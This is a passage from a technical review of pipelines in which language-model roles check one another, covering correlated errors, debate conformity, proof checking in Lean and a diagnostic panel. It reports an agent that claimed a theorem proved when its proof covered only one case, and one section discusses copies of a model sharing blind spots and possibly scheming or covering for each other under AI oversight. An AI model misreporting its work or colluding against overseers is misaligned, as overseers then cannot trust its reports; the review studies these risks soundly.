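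When two of the three instances agreed at first and all three agreed after the three-round debate, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. A lone instance with the right answer was therefore more likely to switch to the majority's answer than to bring the others to its own.

The instances often seem to have switched answers before they wrote any reasoning. The researchers stopped each instance right after it had read what the others wrote and made it answer. Of the Qwen instances that would go on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one, compared with 22% of those revising alone. Much of the written argument may therefore have justified a choice the model had already made. An investigator in a pipeline could likewise give plausible reasons for a concession that was little more than deference.

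The same text also had more influence when the prompt presented it as the reader's own earlier answer than when it attributed the text to another instance. Telling the reader that the other instance had a good record on such questions had more effect than calling it a professor. A designer who introduces the challenger as highly reliable may therefore get more concessions without getting better objections.

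All three models have about 8 to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the models in most serious pipelines. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that small models conform most readily to answers from others, so a larger model would probably lose less of its independence. The instances also had no assigned roles and didn't have to give evidence when they changed an answer.

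### Different models share errors too

High error correlations between roles on one model would matter less if they occurred only between copies of the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions. For pairs of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

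Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The overlap was greater between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and between more accurate models, even those from different developers.

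This measure shows how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas φ shows how often they are wrong together. High values of either are bad for a pipeline, but when two roles give different wrong answers, an adjudicator can at least notice the disagreement.

Several newer studies measure φ or something close to it:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average φ was 0.39, which makes the nine worth about 2.2 independent voters. Rewording the prompt left φ unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.46. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.
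- Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models from nine families on two sets of questions and found slightly more correlated errors within families than across them.
- Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three models decide how 1,189 prediction-market questions had turned out. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 70B was wrong too 77% of the time. The third model came from OpenAI, but the thesis calls it GPT-5 Nano in some places and GPT-4o in others.

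Their figures overlap with those for roles on one model:

| Study | What the pair shares | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ji | Model, with different roles | 0.52 to 0.86 pooled |
| Coburn and colleagues | Model, with different personas | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Kohli | Model family | 0.44 |
| Kohli | Neither model nor family | 0.39 |
| Chen | Model family | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Chen | Neither model nor family | 0.38 to 0.46 |
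| Kota | Neither model nor family | 0.53 to 0.69 |

Measurements of shared error for roles on one model tend to be at the upper end of the range, but they vary at least as much between tasks as between copies of one model and unrelated models. Ji's values for a single pair of roles run from 0.29 to 0.98 depending on the dataset. Kota's values are high even for unrelated models, perhaps because all three models received the same search results, so a missing or misleading source could cause errors in all of them.

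Difficulty explains only part of the correlation. Kohli used 100 human labels per item to estimate how hard people found it. When he shuffled each model's errors among items of similar human difficulty, the average φ fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so the models were failing together on items that people did not find especially hard. Panels of human annotators were roughly twice as independent by the same measure.

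*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found similar errors across models, although its figures are not φ values. On 568 forecasting questions, the size and direction of errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Agreement can still be evidence that an answer is right, even when the roles share errors. In Kota's test, unanimous and highly confident answers covered 47% of the questions and were right 97.9% of the time. Voting also did better than discussion, at 82.9% compared with 76.1%. The reliability of agreement varies by task, so a designer has to measure it on examples with known answers before relying on it.

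### Why a lower correlation may catch few extra errors

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activations. The average correlation was lower for pairs from different families than for pairs from the same family, 0.26 compared with 0.36. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another method of reading the activations, it was higher, 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

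The formula explains why. If both roles have error rates of 20%, lowering φ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping φ at 0.36 reduces joint errors to 6.8%. A more accurate challenger can therefore let fewer errors through than a less accurate one, even if it shares more of the investigator's habits.

Pavlíček and colleagues examined this in a system where an advocate and a challenger quote evidence for and against a claim, and an auditor judges the quotations. They compared the system's errors with those of a single judge, using a measure that is 0 for chance overlap and 1 for complete overlap. Across combinations of models, the overlap ranged from 0.34 to 0.65. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the system's verdicts more independent of the single judge's.

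Averages over pairs can also understate how often all models fail together. Chen expanded the pool to 67 models and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, whereas the pairwise correlations had implied about 2%. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that nearly every model shares some errors. If so, adding more roles or models would not expose those errors.

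All these measurements need an answer key. For pipelines without one, Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial substitute. For example, a tester asks two instances separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. If both instances accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose they jointly accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs and also accept the true one in 6 of those 10. The test detects those 6. In the other 4, both instances are consistently wrong, and their answers look like correct ones. The test therefore gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors, and it is least informative for models that seldom contradict themselves.

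### A model that oversees its own copies

Developers increasingly use language models to evaluate and supervise other models, because people cannot read everything the models produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues show how shared errors distort these evaluations. A judge model marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer. It also marks down a better model for correct answers to questions that the judge would have got wrong. In the extreme case, a model that answered every question the same way each time and graded a copy of itself against its own answers would give the copy a score of 100%.

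Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency among models that are merely similar. Their measure of similarity counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce by chance, since two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. It treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

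In one study, nine judge models marked the answers of 39 models. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Qwen model scored 41%.

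These studies concern blind spots, meaning errors that the overseer does not recognise. Copies may also share dispositions, such as a tendency to skip tedious checks when a result looks obvious. A model with this tendency might skip a check as investigator, then read about the omission as challenger and not object, because it applies the same standard in both roles. Ji's panel may have had a harmless version of this problem on Composed, where every role seems to have been too strict.

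A low φ on factual questions would not rule out shared dispositions, because every instance in those tests is trying to give the right answer. Goel and colleagues mention a more serious possibility, that similarity could help agents cooperate but also help them scheme, that is, pursue aims they hide from the people in charge. None of these experiments tested for that. The concern about dispositions is therefore an inference from the copies having the same weights, and the measured correlations do not estimate how often copies would cover for each other.

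If the inference is right, repeated checks by copies of one model protect much less than they seem to. Suppose a kind of violation occurs ten times and an overseer has a 20% chance of missing each one. If the ten checks are independent, the chance of missing all ten is about one in ten million. But if the 20% is the chance that the model never objects to this kind of violation, every copy has the same blind spot, and the chance of missing all ten is 20%.

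A copy of the model can still catch accidents, such as a slip in one run or an error that arose from one long conversation. It is least useful against conduct the model regularly considers acceptable. Tests with planted violations could miss this weakness, because their writers will probably choose actions the model already recognises as wrong.

An overseer from another developer has different weights from the model it checks, but the benefit of choosing one may be shrinking. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. Their data come from multiple-choice tests and from open models that are now old, so the trend may not have continued. If it has, the models best able to check work that people cannot will also be the most likely to miss the same errors as the models they oversee.

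## Experiments that change the checker: other models, outside evidence, training

A designer can try to reduce shared errors as well as measure them. The challenger can run on another developer's model, consult evidence that no model produced, use a different method from the investigator's to reach its verdict, or be trained as a critic. Researchers have tested all of these changes, though rarely with equal compute.

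### A checker from another family

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open models solve problems from nine benchmarks and judge solutions as correct or incorrect. Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family (a small Qwen3 and a large one, for example) and those of models from other families.

To score a pairing, they suppose that the solver keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. The accuracy of the accepted answers then approaches the checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, so

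gain = precision − the solver's own accuracy.

Suppose a solver is right 80% of the time and a checker accepts 95% of its right answers. If the checker also accepts 40% of the wrong ones, its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or about 90%, a gain of 10 points. If it accepts 80% of the wrong ones, precision is only 83% and the gain is less than 3 points. In trials with real pairs of models, this formula predicted the actual improvement more accurately when the solver had more attempts.

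For the strongest reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the gain from checking was largest when the solver and checker came from different model families, smaller when they shared a family and close to zero when a model checked itself. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong solutions that came from themselves or their own family. One likely reason Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained so little from self-checking is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These older families did gain something from checking their own work.

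The comparison probably overstates the value of using a checker from a different model family. A strong model makes few errors, mostly on hard problems, so it has little to correct when it checks its own work. When it checks other families, the average includes models as small as half a billion parameters, which make far more errors. A fairer test would keep the solver fixed and change only the checker. Lu and colleagues also found that checkers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own. This result may have the same problem, since accurate models tend to write similar solutions.

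The gain also depended on the task. Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, where checking is easier than solving, showed a higher gain than questions of fact.

### Mixed teams and what they can look up

*Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) used different models as opponents. In its system, CARP, one team looks for evidence for a claim and another looks for evidence against it. Each agent then reads the other team's case and may change its position if it explains why, and a moderator gives the verdict. In the mixed version, two models each draft every message and one of them merges the drafts, while in the single-model version one model writes a draft and revises it.

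The table shows the results on 2,962 claims about Wikipedia content. The scores are F1 scores averaged over supported and refuted claims, with a maximum of 100:

| Evidence | GPT-4o only | Claude 3.5 only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, memory only | 68.5 | 64.7 | 65.6 |
| Documents the system found | 72.6 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| The right documents, supplied | 94.0 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

When the system searched for documents, the mixed team beat the better single-model team by about half a point. On a second dataset and with a pair of smaller models, the lead was between half a point and two points. Some of the lead may come from the extra draft. Lo and colleagues did not rule this out by testing a team in which one model wrote two separate drafts.

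When the models couldn't look anything up, the mixed team scored about three points lower than GPT-4o on this dataset and up to four points lower on the other. The two models recalled different facts, and with no way to check them, the moderator tended to reject the claim, even when it was true. Adding a second model for independence can therefore make the results less accurate if it has less knowledge than the first and nothing can settle their disagreements.

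In this system, finding the right documents would have improved accuracy far more than mixing models did. Supplying those documents raised every version's accuracy by about 21 points (bottom row). For the hardest claims in the second dataset, which need evidence from four articles, the rise was 8 or 9 points. Removing the opposing teams lowered the smaller models' accuracy by 1.5 to 3.2 points, although that also removed many of the model calls.

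### Evidence that no model wrote

Outside evidence can help a same-model challenger catch misconceptions it shares with the investigator, because a test result does not depend on what any model believes. If 40% of the investigator's errors are shared misconceptions, the challenger can catch at most 60% of all errors without outside evidence. If a test or document would expose half of those misconceptions, the maximum rises to 80%. The model still has to choose the right test and read the result correctly.

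A proof assistant is one of the strictest outside checks. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof and rejects any invalid step, even if the instance that wrote the proof misjudged it as correct.

She and Wang (2026), in *KAPPA*, describe software that uses Lean to check the proofs in statistics papers. It divides the work among instances of two Anthropic models, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 doing most of the writing and Claude Opus 5.5 the reviewing. A theorem goes through these stages:

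1. A drafter translates the theorem and each step of the paper's proof into Lean, leaving the proofs of the steps blank.
2. A reviewer called the gate compares the translation with the paper, including its conditions, constants and definitions. If it approves, the software records a fingerprint of the statement so that nobody can change it unnoticed.
3. A prover fills in the steps by the paper's own route. If the paper's reason for a step fails, the prover must leave a gap there and not look for another proof, because the question is whether the published argument works.
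4. An auditor recompiles everything, compares the fingerprints and runs a script that lists every assumption the proof uses.
5. If a step looks wrong, an issue checker tries to build a counterexample in Lean, and a further instance must confirm the problem before it goes into the record.

Every theorem ends with one of four verdicts: verified, verified under named assumptions, issue recorded, or unfinished. A demonstration paper includes a lemma that x² ≥ x for every real number, on the grounds that x and x − 1 "always have the same sign". The prover could not justify that step. The issue checker tried x = 1/2, where x² is 1/4, and Lean confirmed that the lemma is false.

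This pipeline uses a cheaper model for the writing roles, but an earlier version used the stronger model in every role. That same-model version cost about $68 to check a short test paper with three results. It got every verdict right in both of its runs, though the sample is tiny. Switching to the cheaper model, shortening the instructions and using more scripts cut the cost to about $16, and the verdicts stayed the same.

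### Three published papers with known errors

She and Wang then tested KAPPA on three published papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The agents saw the uncorrected versions and had no internet access. KAPPA found the error in all three papers, at the step identified in the correction.

One of the papers, on comparing two forecasters with a betting score, claims that the score averages at most 1 whatever stopping rule the user follows. The issue checker built a counterexample with a single fair coin, where the score is 1.5 on one side and 1 on the other and so averages 1.25. Lean verified the calculation. KAPPA also recorded nine problems in the three papers that do not appear in any correction, mostly missing conditions in special cases. She and Wang checked all nine by hand and found no false alarms.

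They also gave the same papers to Opus 5.5 without the pipeline, once as a single agent with Lean and once as a chat without tools. The papers contain 23 results within the scope of the test:

| | KAPPA | One agent with Lean | Chat without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Paper's full statement proved in Lean, without conditions | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrowed statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

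Even the chat found the published error in every paper, so catching the main mistakes didn't require a team of roles. The pipeline's lead in correct classifications came entirely from the longest paper, where the direct methods overlooked some missing conditions. The pipeline's larger advantage was that its verdicts were more reliable. For example, the single agent reported one theorem as proved although its Lean file covered only one of the theorem's two cases, and its summary didn't mention this.

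The test did not equalize compute. KAPPA cost between $36 and $65 per paper, and a single agent with the same budget might have gone back over the longest paper. She and Wang also chose the papers knowing where the errors were, and the models may have seen two of the corrections in training. The third correction appeared in September 2026, after the models' training data ended in June.

### What Lean does not check

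Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. One of She and Wang's example papers claims that a single constant C gives a bound for every sample size n. If the drafter let C depend on n, the statement would be weaker and much easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

A false assumption can cause the same kind of failure, because any statement can be proved from it. In one of the published papers, the gate rejected a draft partly because the drafter had added a false assumption. Lean would have accepted the resulting theorem, even though proving it would have shown nothing about the paper.

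Only language models make this comparison before KAPPA gives a verdict, and both models come from the same developer. If the drafter and the gate misread a definition in the same way, Lean will check the wrong theorem. The models can therefore still share errors, but only in matching the formal statements and assumptions to the paper. KAPPA's report prints the main formal statements beside their places in the paper so that a person can compare them.

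The reports themselves are ordinary prose, and an independent instance checks them against the recorded results. It found 9 to 25 problems in each of 14 first drafts. Twelve of the drafts had at least one major problem, usually a claim that the records did not support. Much like the challenger in the ticket shop case, this fact-checker compares a draft with records instead of just judging whether it sounds right.

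### Checks that the planner writes in advance

Most investigations cannot use Lean, but many can use ordinary software tests. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriMAP, a system in which the planner writes the checks before work starts. For every subtask, the planner specifies the required output and adds tests, some as short Python programs and some as plain-language criteria for another instance to apply. It has no access to the benchmark's own tests. A result has to pass every check. If it fails three times, the planner uses the record of the failures to write a new plan.

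GPT-4.1 was the planner, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the work and applied the plain-language criteria. Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with GPT-4.1 working alone and with a similar team whose checker received only the instructions for each subtask:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone | Team, general checker | Team, planner's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions across several documents | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% |
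| Short programs | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% |
| Hard programming | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| School mathematics | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% |

The strong model alone beat the team with the general checker on four of the five benchmarks, so delegating to a weaker model usually lost more accuracy than general checking restored. The planner's checks more than made up for that loss, although the team's lead over GPT-4.1 alone was only 0.4 points on olympiad problems and six of 148 tasks in hard programming. With a different planner, the team could do much worse than the planner alone. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of the document questions correctly by itself, while VeriMAP answered 64.6% correctly with Claude Sonnet 4 as its planner.

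One olympiad problem shows what the written checks add. It asks which x can never solve the following equation, whatever the value of a:

(1 + a)x⁴ + x³ − (3a + 2)x² − 4a = 0.

Collecting the terms in a gives

x⁴ + x³ − 2x² + a(x⁴ − 3x² − 4) = 0.

The bracket is zero at x = 2 and x = −2, so a has no effect there, and GPT-4o-mini gave both values as the answer. Only 2 is right, because at x = −2 the other terms also add up to zero and the equation holds for every a. The general checker approved both values. The planner's Python test put each value into the whole equation and rejected −2, and the next attempt gave the correct answer.

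On the hard programming tasks, the general checker passed faulty programs in 71.6% of tasks. Only 28.4% of the programs were correct, so it must have passed every faulty one. The planner's checks reduced wrong passes to 23.0% of tasks, but they also rejected correct programs in 21.6%, evidently because some of the tests were too strict or wrong. The general checker rejected no correct programs. On the olympiad problems, wrong answers still passed in 55.4% of cases.

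A test that runs as code gives the same result whichever model wrote the program, but a model decided what to test. If the planner misunderstands the task, its instructions and its tests will contain the same misunderstanding.

### Hiding the draft from the checker

A planner that writes its checks before a draft exists can't be influenced by the draft. A pipeline can get a similar benefit later by withholding the draft from the checker. Chain-of-Verification (2024), one of the earlier methods that Lu and colleagues review, has a model write questions to fact-check its own text. The wording of such questions matters because "Did the errors begin at 14:04?" reveals the investigator's claim, whereas a fresh instance asked "When did the errors begin?" has to find the time itself. With the server log, it would answer 13:58. If it had to rely on the model's memory, it might well repeat the original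 mistake.

Other methods in their review start from the answer and work backwards to recover part of the question. Suppose a cyclist rides 45 km in 3 hours and the solver gives the speed as 15 km/h. The checker receives the speed and the time and has to work out the distance. This takes a different calculation, so a slip in the division is unlikely to recur. The check would still miss a misreading of the problem, for instance if the 3 hours included an hour's rest that neither instance subtracted.

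Withholding information from same-model challengers has less direct evidence behind it than its appeal suggests. Neither the two truck incidents nor Song's review experiment settled whether it helps.

### Changing one model from the inside

The wording of a question can also cause every role to make the same mistake. If the ticket shop's owners ask "Why did the release take the site down?", the planner, the investigator and the challenger all start by assuming that the release was the cause. Kim and Torr try to correct for this in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) by changing the model's internal state as it writes.

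They start with pairs of prompts that differ only in their slant, such as requests for evidence that supports or challenges the claim that a food additive is harmful. Subtracting the model's activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer) for one prompt from those for the other, and averaging over the pairs, gives a direction v associated with the slant. While the model writes its answer, they shift its activations h along that direction:

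h ← h + αv.

MoLaCE (Mixture of Latent Concept Experts) uses seven strengths α from −3 to 3, so one set of model weights gives seven different probabilities for each possible next token. It then combines the seven in a weighted average. The averaging weights depend on how closely the prompt's activations align with v, so a slanted question gets a different mixture from a neutral one.

Kim and Torr tested three small models on questions with a neutral wording and two slanted ones. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B was right under all three wordings 29.9% of the time. Debate among four instances reduced this to 12.1%, and MoLaCE raised it to 59.1%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 4.4% on its own, 2.0% with debate and 23.0% with MoLaCE. The comparison with debate is less certain than the gap suggests. Of the 12 scores for plain debate on TruthfulQA, 11 match a whole number out of 99, so they may come from a sample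 of 99 of the 817 questions. But on MMLU, MoLaCE lowered the share of questions Llama got right under all three wordings from 59.0% to 49.9%.

The seven versions differ, but it is hard to tell which one is right. On about 70% of the questions, at least one of the Llama versions gave a correct answer, twice the rate of the unaltered model. However, picking the correct version each time would require an answer key, and with seven attempts some will be right by luck. A majority vote over the seven did poorly.

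MoLaCE produces a single answer and no objections, so it is more likely to improve the investigator than to replace the challenger. It also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out most commercial models.

### Training a critic in two stages

Training can change what a checker notices, but ordinary reasoning training does not seem to make a model better at checking its own work. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training. The trained models solved many more problems and were better at checking solutions from other model families. But they were also more likely to accept their own wrong solutions and gained less from self-checking.

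In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to criticise. An actor answers a question, a critic judges the answer and suggests changes, and the actor revises. Both start from the same base model, but during the main training only the critic's weights change. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many outputs and those that earn a higher reward become more likely.

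The obvious reward, whether the revised answer is correct, made the critic too cautious. It protected correct answers but did not get much better at repairing wrong ones. An extra reward for turning wrong answers into right ones made the critic urge changes that spoiled correct answers. In both cases the critic got better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other, so gains on one side of the condition for a useful challenger tended to bring losses on the other.

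The solution was to train the two skills in order. In the first stage, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. In the second, it is mainly the correctness of the revised answer that counts:

reward = (1 if the revised answer is correct) + 0.2 × (1 if the critic's verdict is correct).

A penalty also keeps the critic from drifting far from the first-stage model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the actor's accuracy was as follows:

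| Benchmark | No critic | Critic trained on example critiques | Two-stage critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 45.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| AQuA, algebra | 63.4% | 59.5% | 65.8% |

The share of correct verdicts on MATH rose from 67.6% for the critic trained on examples to 85.2% for the two-stage critic. The benefit extended to SVAMP, a set of word problems not used in training, where accuracy rose from 80.3% without a critic to 89.7%.

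Xi and colleagues also made the equal-compute comparison that most studies of critics lack. They put K answers through criticism and revision and compared the result with a vote among 3K separate answers. Using the trained critic gave better results for the same compute. This is some of the best evidence for a challenger that starts from the investigator's own model, although the models are small and the critic's weights differ from the actor's after training.

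In the first stage, a critic that rejects a wrong answer earns full reward even if the fault it describes is imaginary. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses this problem in mathematical proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare. It trains a model to verify proofs and uses a second check, called meta-verification, on the verifier's findings. According to the paper, this greatly reduced the number of invented issues. The trained verifier then helps train the model that writes the proofs, and the writer is rewarded for finding and fixing faults in its own work before submitting it.

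### When the reward comes from the same model

Both of Critique-RL's stages depend on known answers, which are outside evidence applied during training. Without them, the reward has to come from a model's own judgement, and training can then strengthen a shared misconception. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 80% of runs and the right one in 20%. A judge with the same weights approves an answer whenever it would have given that answer itself, so it approves the wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20%. If training reweights the answers by their approval rates, the share of wrong answers rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

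In SAGE, Peng and colleagues train a single model for four roles at once, using both kinds of reward. The Challenger writes problems, the Planner outlines a solution, the Solver answers, and the Critic scores the problems and plans. Each role's rewards are compared only with other rewards for that role, so a role with generous scoring does not dominate the training. For the Solver, 60% of the reward comes from an outside check, such as running the code, 20% from the Critic's score for the plan, and 20% from correct formatting. Half of the Planner's reward is the Critic's score. The Critic earns rewards only for correct formatting, so nothing directly trains it to judge well.

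The gains were small. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 50.1% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 55.7% to 55.9% for Qwen3-4B. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, it rose from 40.4% to 42.0%, and leaving out the Critic's training removed the whole gain. These scores measure the model's answers, not whether the Critic catches errors in a draft.

Longer training showed that the Critic's scores could miss a decline in the model's accuracy. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on separate validation problems peaked at 69.5% after 100 to 140 steps, then fell to 61.6% by step 240. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model became too specialised in its own problems. Over the whole run, the pool of problems the Critic had approved grew from about 1,100 to more than 20,000, and approvals sped up just as accuracy peaked. The decline showed up only on problems whose answers came from outside the model.

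## Whole systems: medical diagnosis, code review and mathematics

Systems that include a challenger have diagnosed difficult medical cases more accurately than doctors and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results are closer to real use than tests of single components, because the challenger has to work alongside the other roles, the tools and the adjudicator. But they can't show that the challenger is the reason for the success, because these systems usually also have a capable model, long instructions, several attempts at each problem and outside evidence. To separate the challenger's effect from the others, we need the score of the same model working alone and the score of the system with only the challenger removed.

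### One model as five doctors

The best-known example is the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, developed at Microsoft. One language model plays a panel of five doctors:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | Keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and updates it after each finding |
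| Dr. Test-Chooser | Picks up to three tests per round that best separate the leading conditions |
| Dr. Challenger | Looks for signs that the panel is stuck on its first idea, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could falsify the leading diagnosis |
| Dr. Stewardship | Suggests cheaper tests that would reveal the same thing and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little |
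| Dr. Checklist | Checks that the tests exist under the names given and that the panel's reasoning is consistent |

After discussing the case, the panel agrees either to ask the patient questions, to order tests or, if it is certain enough, to give a final diagnosis.

If any challenger that shares the investigator's model can help, Dr. Challenger should, because it has two advantages over most of the challengers in earlier experiments. It objects during the investigation, so its objections can change which evidence the panel collects. It can also respond to a doubtful diagnosis by proposing a test whose result doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

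### A patient who answers only what is asked

Nori and colleagues built their benchmark from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard and instructive. The doctor or model at first sees only two or three sentences about the patient and has to learn everything else by asking questions and ordering tests. In one case, the opening sentences say that a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around the tonsils, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped.

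Another model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and releases a finding only in reply to a specific request. In early trials it replied "not available" when a test was missing from the file, so the player could infer that the test would not lead to the diagnosis. It now invents a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

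A judge running on OpenAI's o3 compares the final diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or more means that the patient's treatment would be largely the same, and counts as correct. Since the panel also ran on o3 in the main tests, the judge might have favoured its own model's mistakes, but giving it the published diagnosis removes most of that risk. When physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the judge on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

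The benchmark also adds up what the investigation would cost, at $300 per visit plus the price of each test at a large American health system.

### What the panel added

With o3 in every role, the results were as follows:

| Version | Correct diagnoses | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Panel with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Panel without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
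| Several panels, with another panel choosing the diagnosis | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The third row is the fairest test of the roles, because the second adds a budget tracker and the fourth adds repeated sampling. Its gain over o3 alone is 3.3 points, or ten cases out of 304, which Nori and colleagues report was not statistically significant.

That result also gives a rough idea of how many correct diagnoses the panel lost. If the significance threshold was the usual 5%, a net gain of ten could be non-significant only if the two versions differed on at least 32 cases. The panel would then have corrected at least 21 wrong diagnoses and changed at least 11 correct ones to wrong. At those minimums, it corrected about a third of o3's 65 errors and lost about 5% of its 239 correct answers. At the same rates, it would stop raising accuracy once the model alone was right about 88% of the time. Some of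 these changes would have happened between any two runs of o3, even without a panel.

The ensemble's gain over o3 alone was significant, but it combines the effect of the roles with the effect of making several attempts. Running several panels solved 11 more cases than running one, about the same gain as one panel had made over o3. Nori and colleagues compared the ensemble with a single run of o3, not with several runs and a final choice among them. They treat computing cost as unimportant, since running the model costs about $0.15 per case and the tests cost thousands of dollars. That is sensible for a hospital, but it leaves open whether running o3 alone several times would have done as well.

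Across models from several developers, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average, with the largest gains for the weaker models. We would expect this pattern from the condition for a useful challenger, because weaker models leave more errors to correct. But weaker models may also benefit simply from being told to keep a list of possible diagnoses.

The savings are better established than the gain in accuracy. The panel without a budget reduced o3's costs by 40%, a highly significant difference. The roles that choose and veto tests probably account for most of the savings.

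### The Science version

Microsoft published a newer version of the study in *Science* on 22 October 2026, with GPT-5 as the main model. On the same 304 cases, the panel was right 83.2% of the time. Generalist doctors with access to reference works and the internet were right 36.1% of the time, and those without that access 22.3%. Most news reports led with the comparison with doctors.

GPT-5 without the panel was right on 78.9% of the cases, according to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the study. About 43 of the 47 points between the doctors and the full system therefore come from the model, and about 4 from the panel. Antipov's Russian report, *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026), makes the same point. The panel added 4.3 points, or 13 cases, close to the ten it added with o3.

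Costs again fell more clearly, from $8,409 per case for GPT-5 alone to about $5,430 with the panel. The doctors with references spent $4,725. A version with a budget was right on 80.9% of cases, more than GPT-5 alone, and spent $2,241, about a quarter as much.

The study also included 325 cases from emergency departments, where the system was right 80.3% of the time and doctors 46.8%. This suggests that the system's success isn't limited to medical puzzles. But the comparison is between the whole system and doctors, so it doesn't show how much the panel contributed.

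Antipov sets out limits to even the comparison with doctors. The doctors were generalists working alone, while a hospital would normally send such cases to specialists or a team. The system read prepared records and never examined a patient. All 15 authors work for Microsoft and own its shares.

### How much of the credit belongs to Dr. Challenger

None of the five versions in the preprint removes Dr. Challenger while keeping the other four doctors. The comparisons reported from the *Science* study are also between the full panel and the model alone. The evidence for this role therefore comes from reading individual cases.

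Nori and colleagues reviewed cases where the panel and o3 disagreed. The panel often looked for evidence against its current hypothesis and changed course, while o3 seemed to stick with its first one. They attribute the panel's behavior to both Dr. Hypothesis's explicit list and Dr. Challenger's objections.

In their main example, the panel avoided an error because its first list of possible diagnoses was better, which left the challenger no wrong draft to attack. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. In the panel, Dr. Hypothesis suggested in the first round that the patient might have swallowed something poisonous in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and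 a blood test confirmed the diagnosis, at a total cost of $795.

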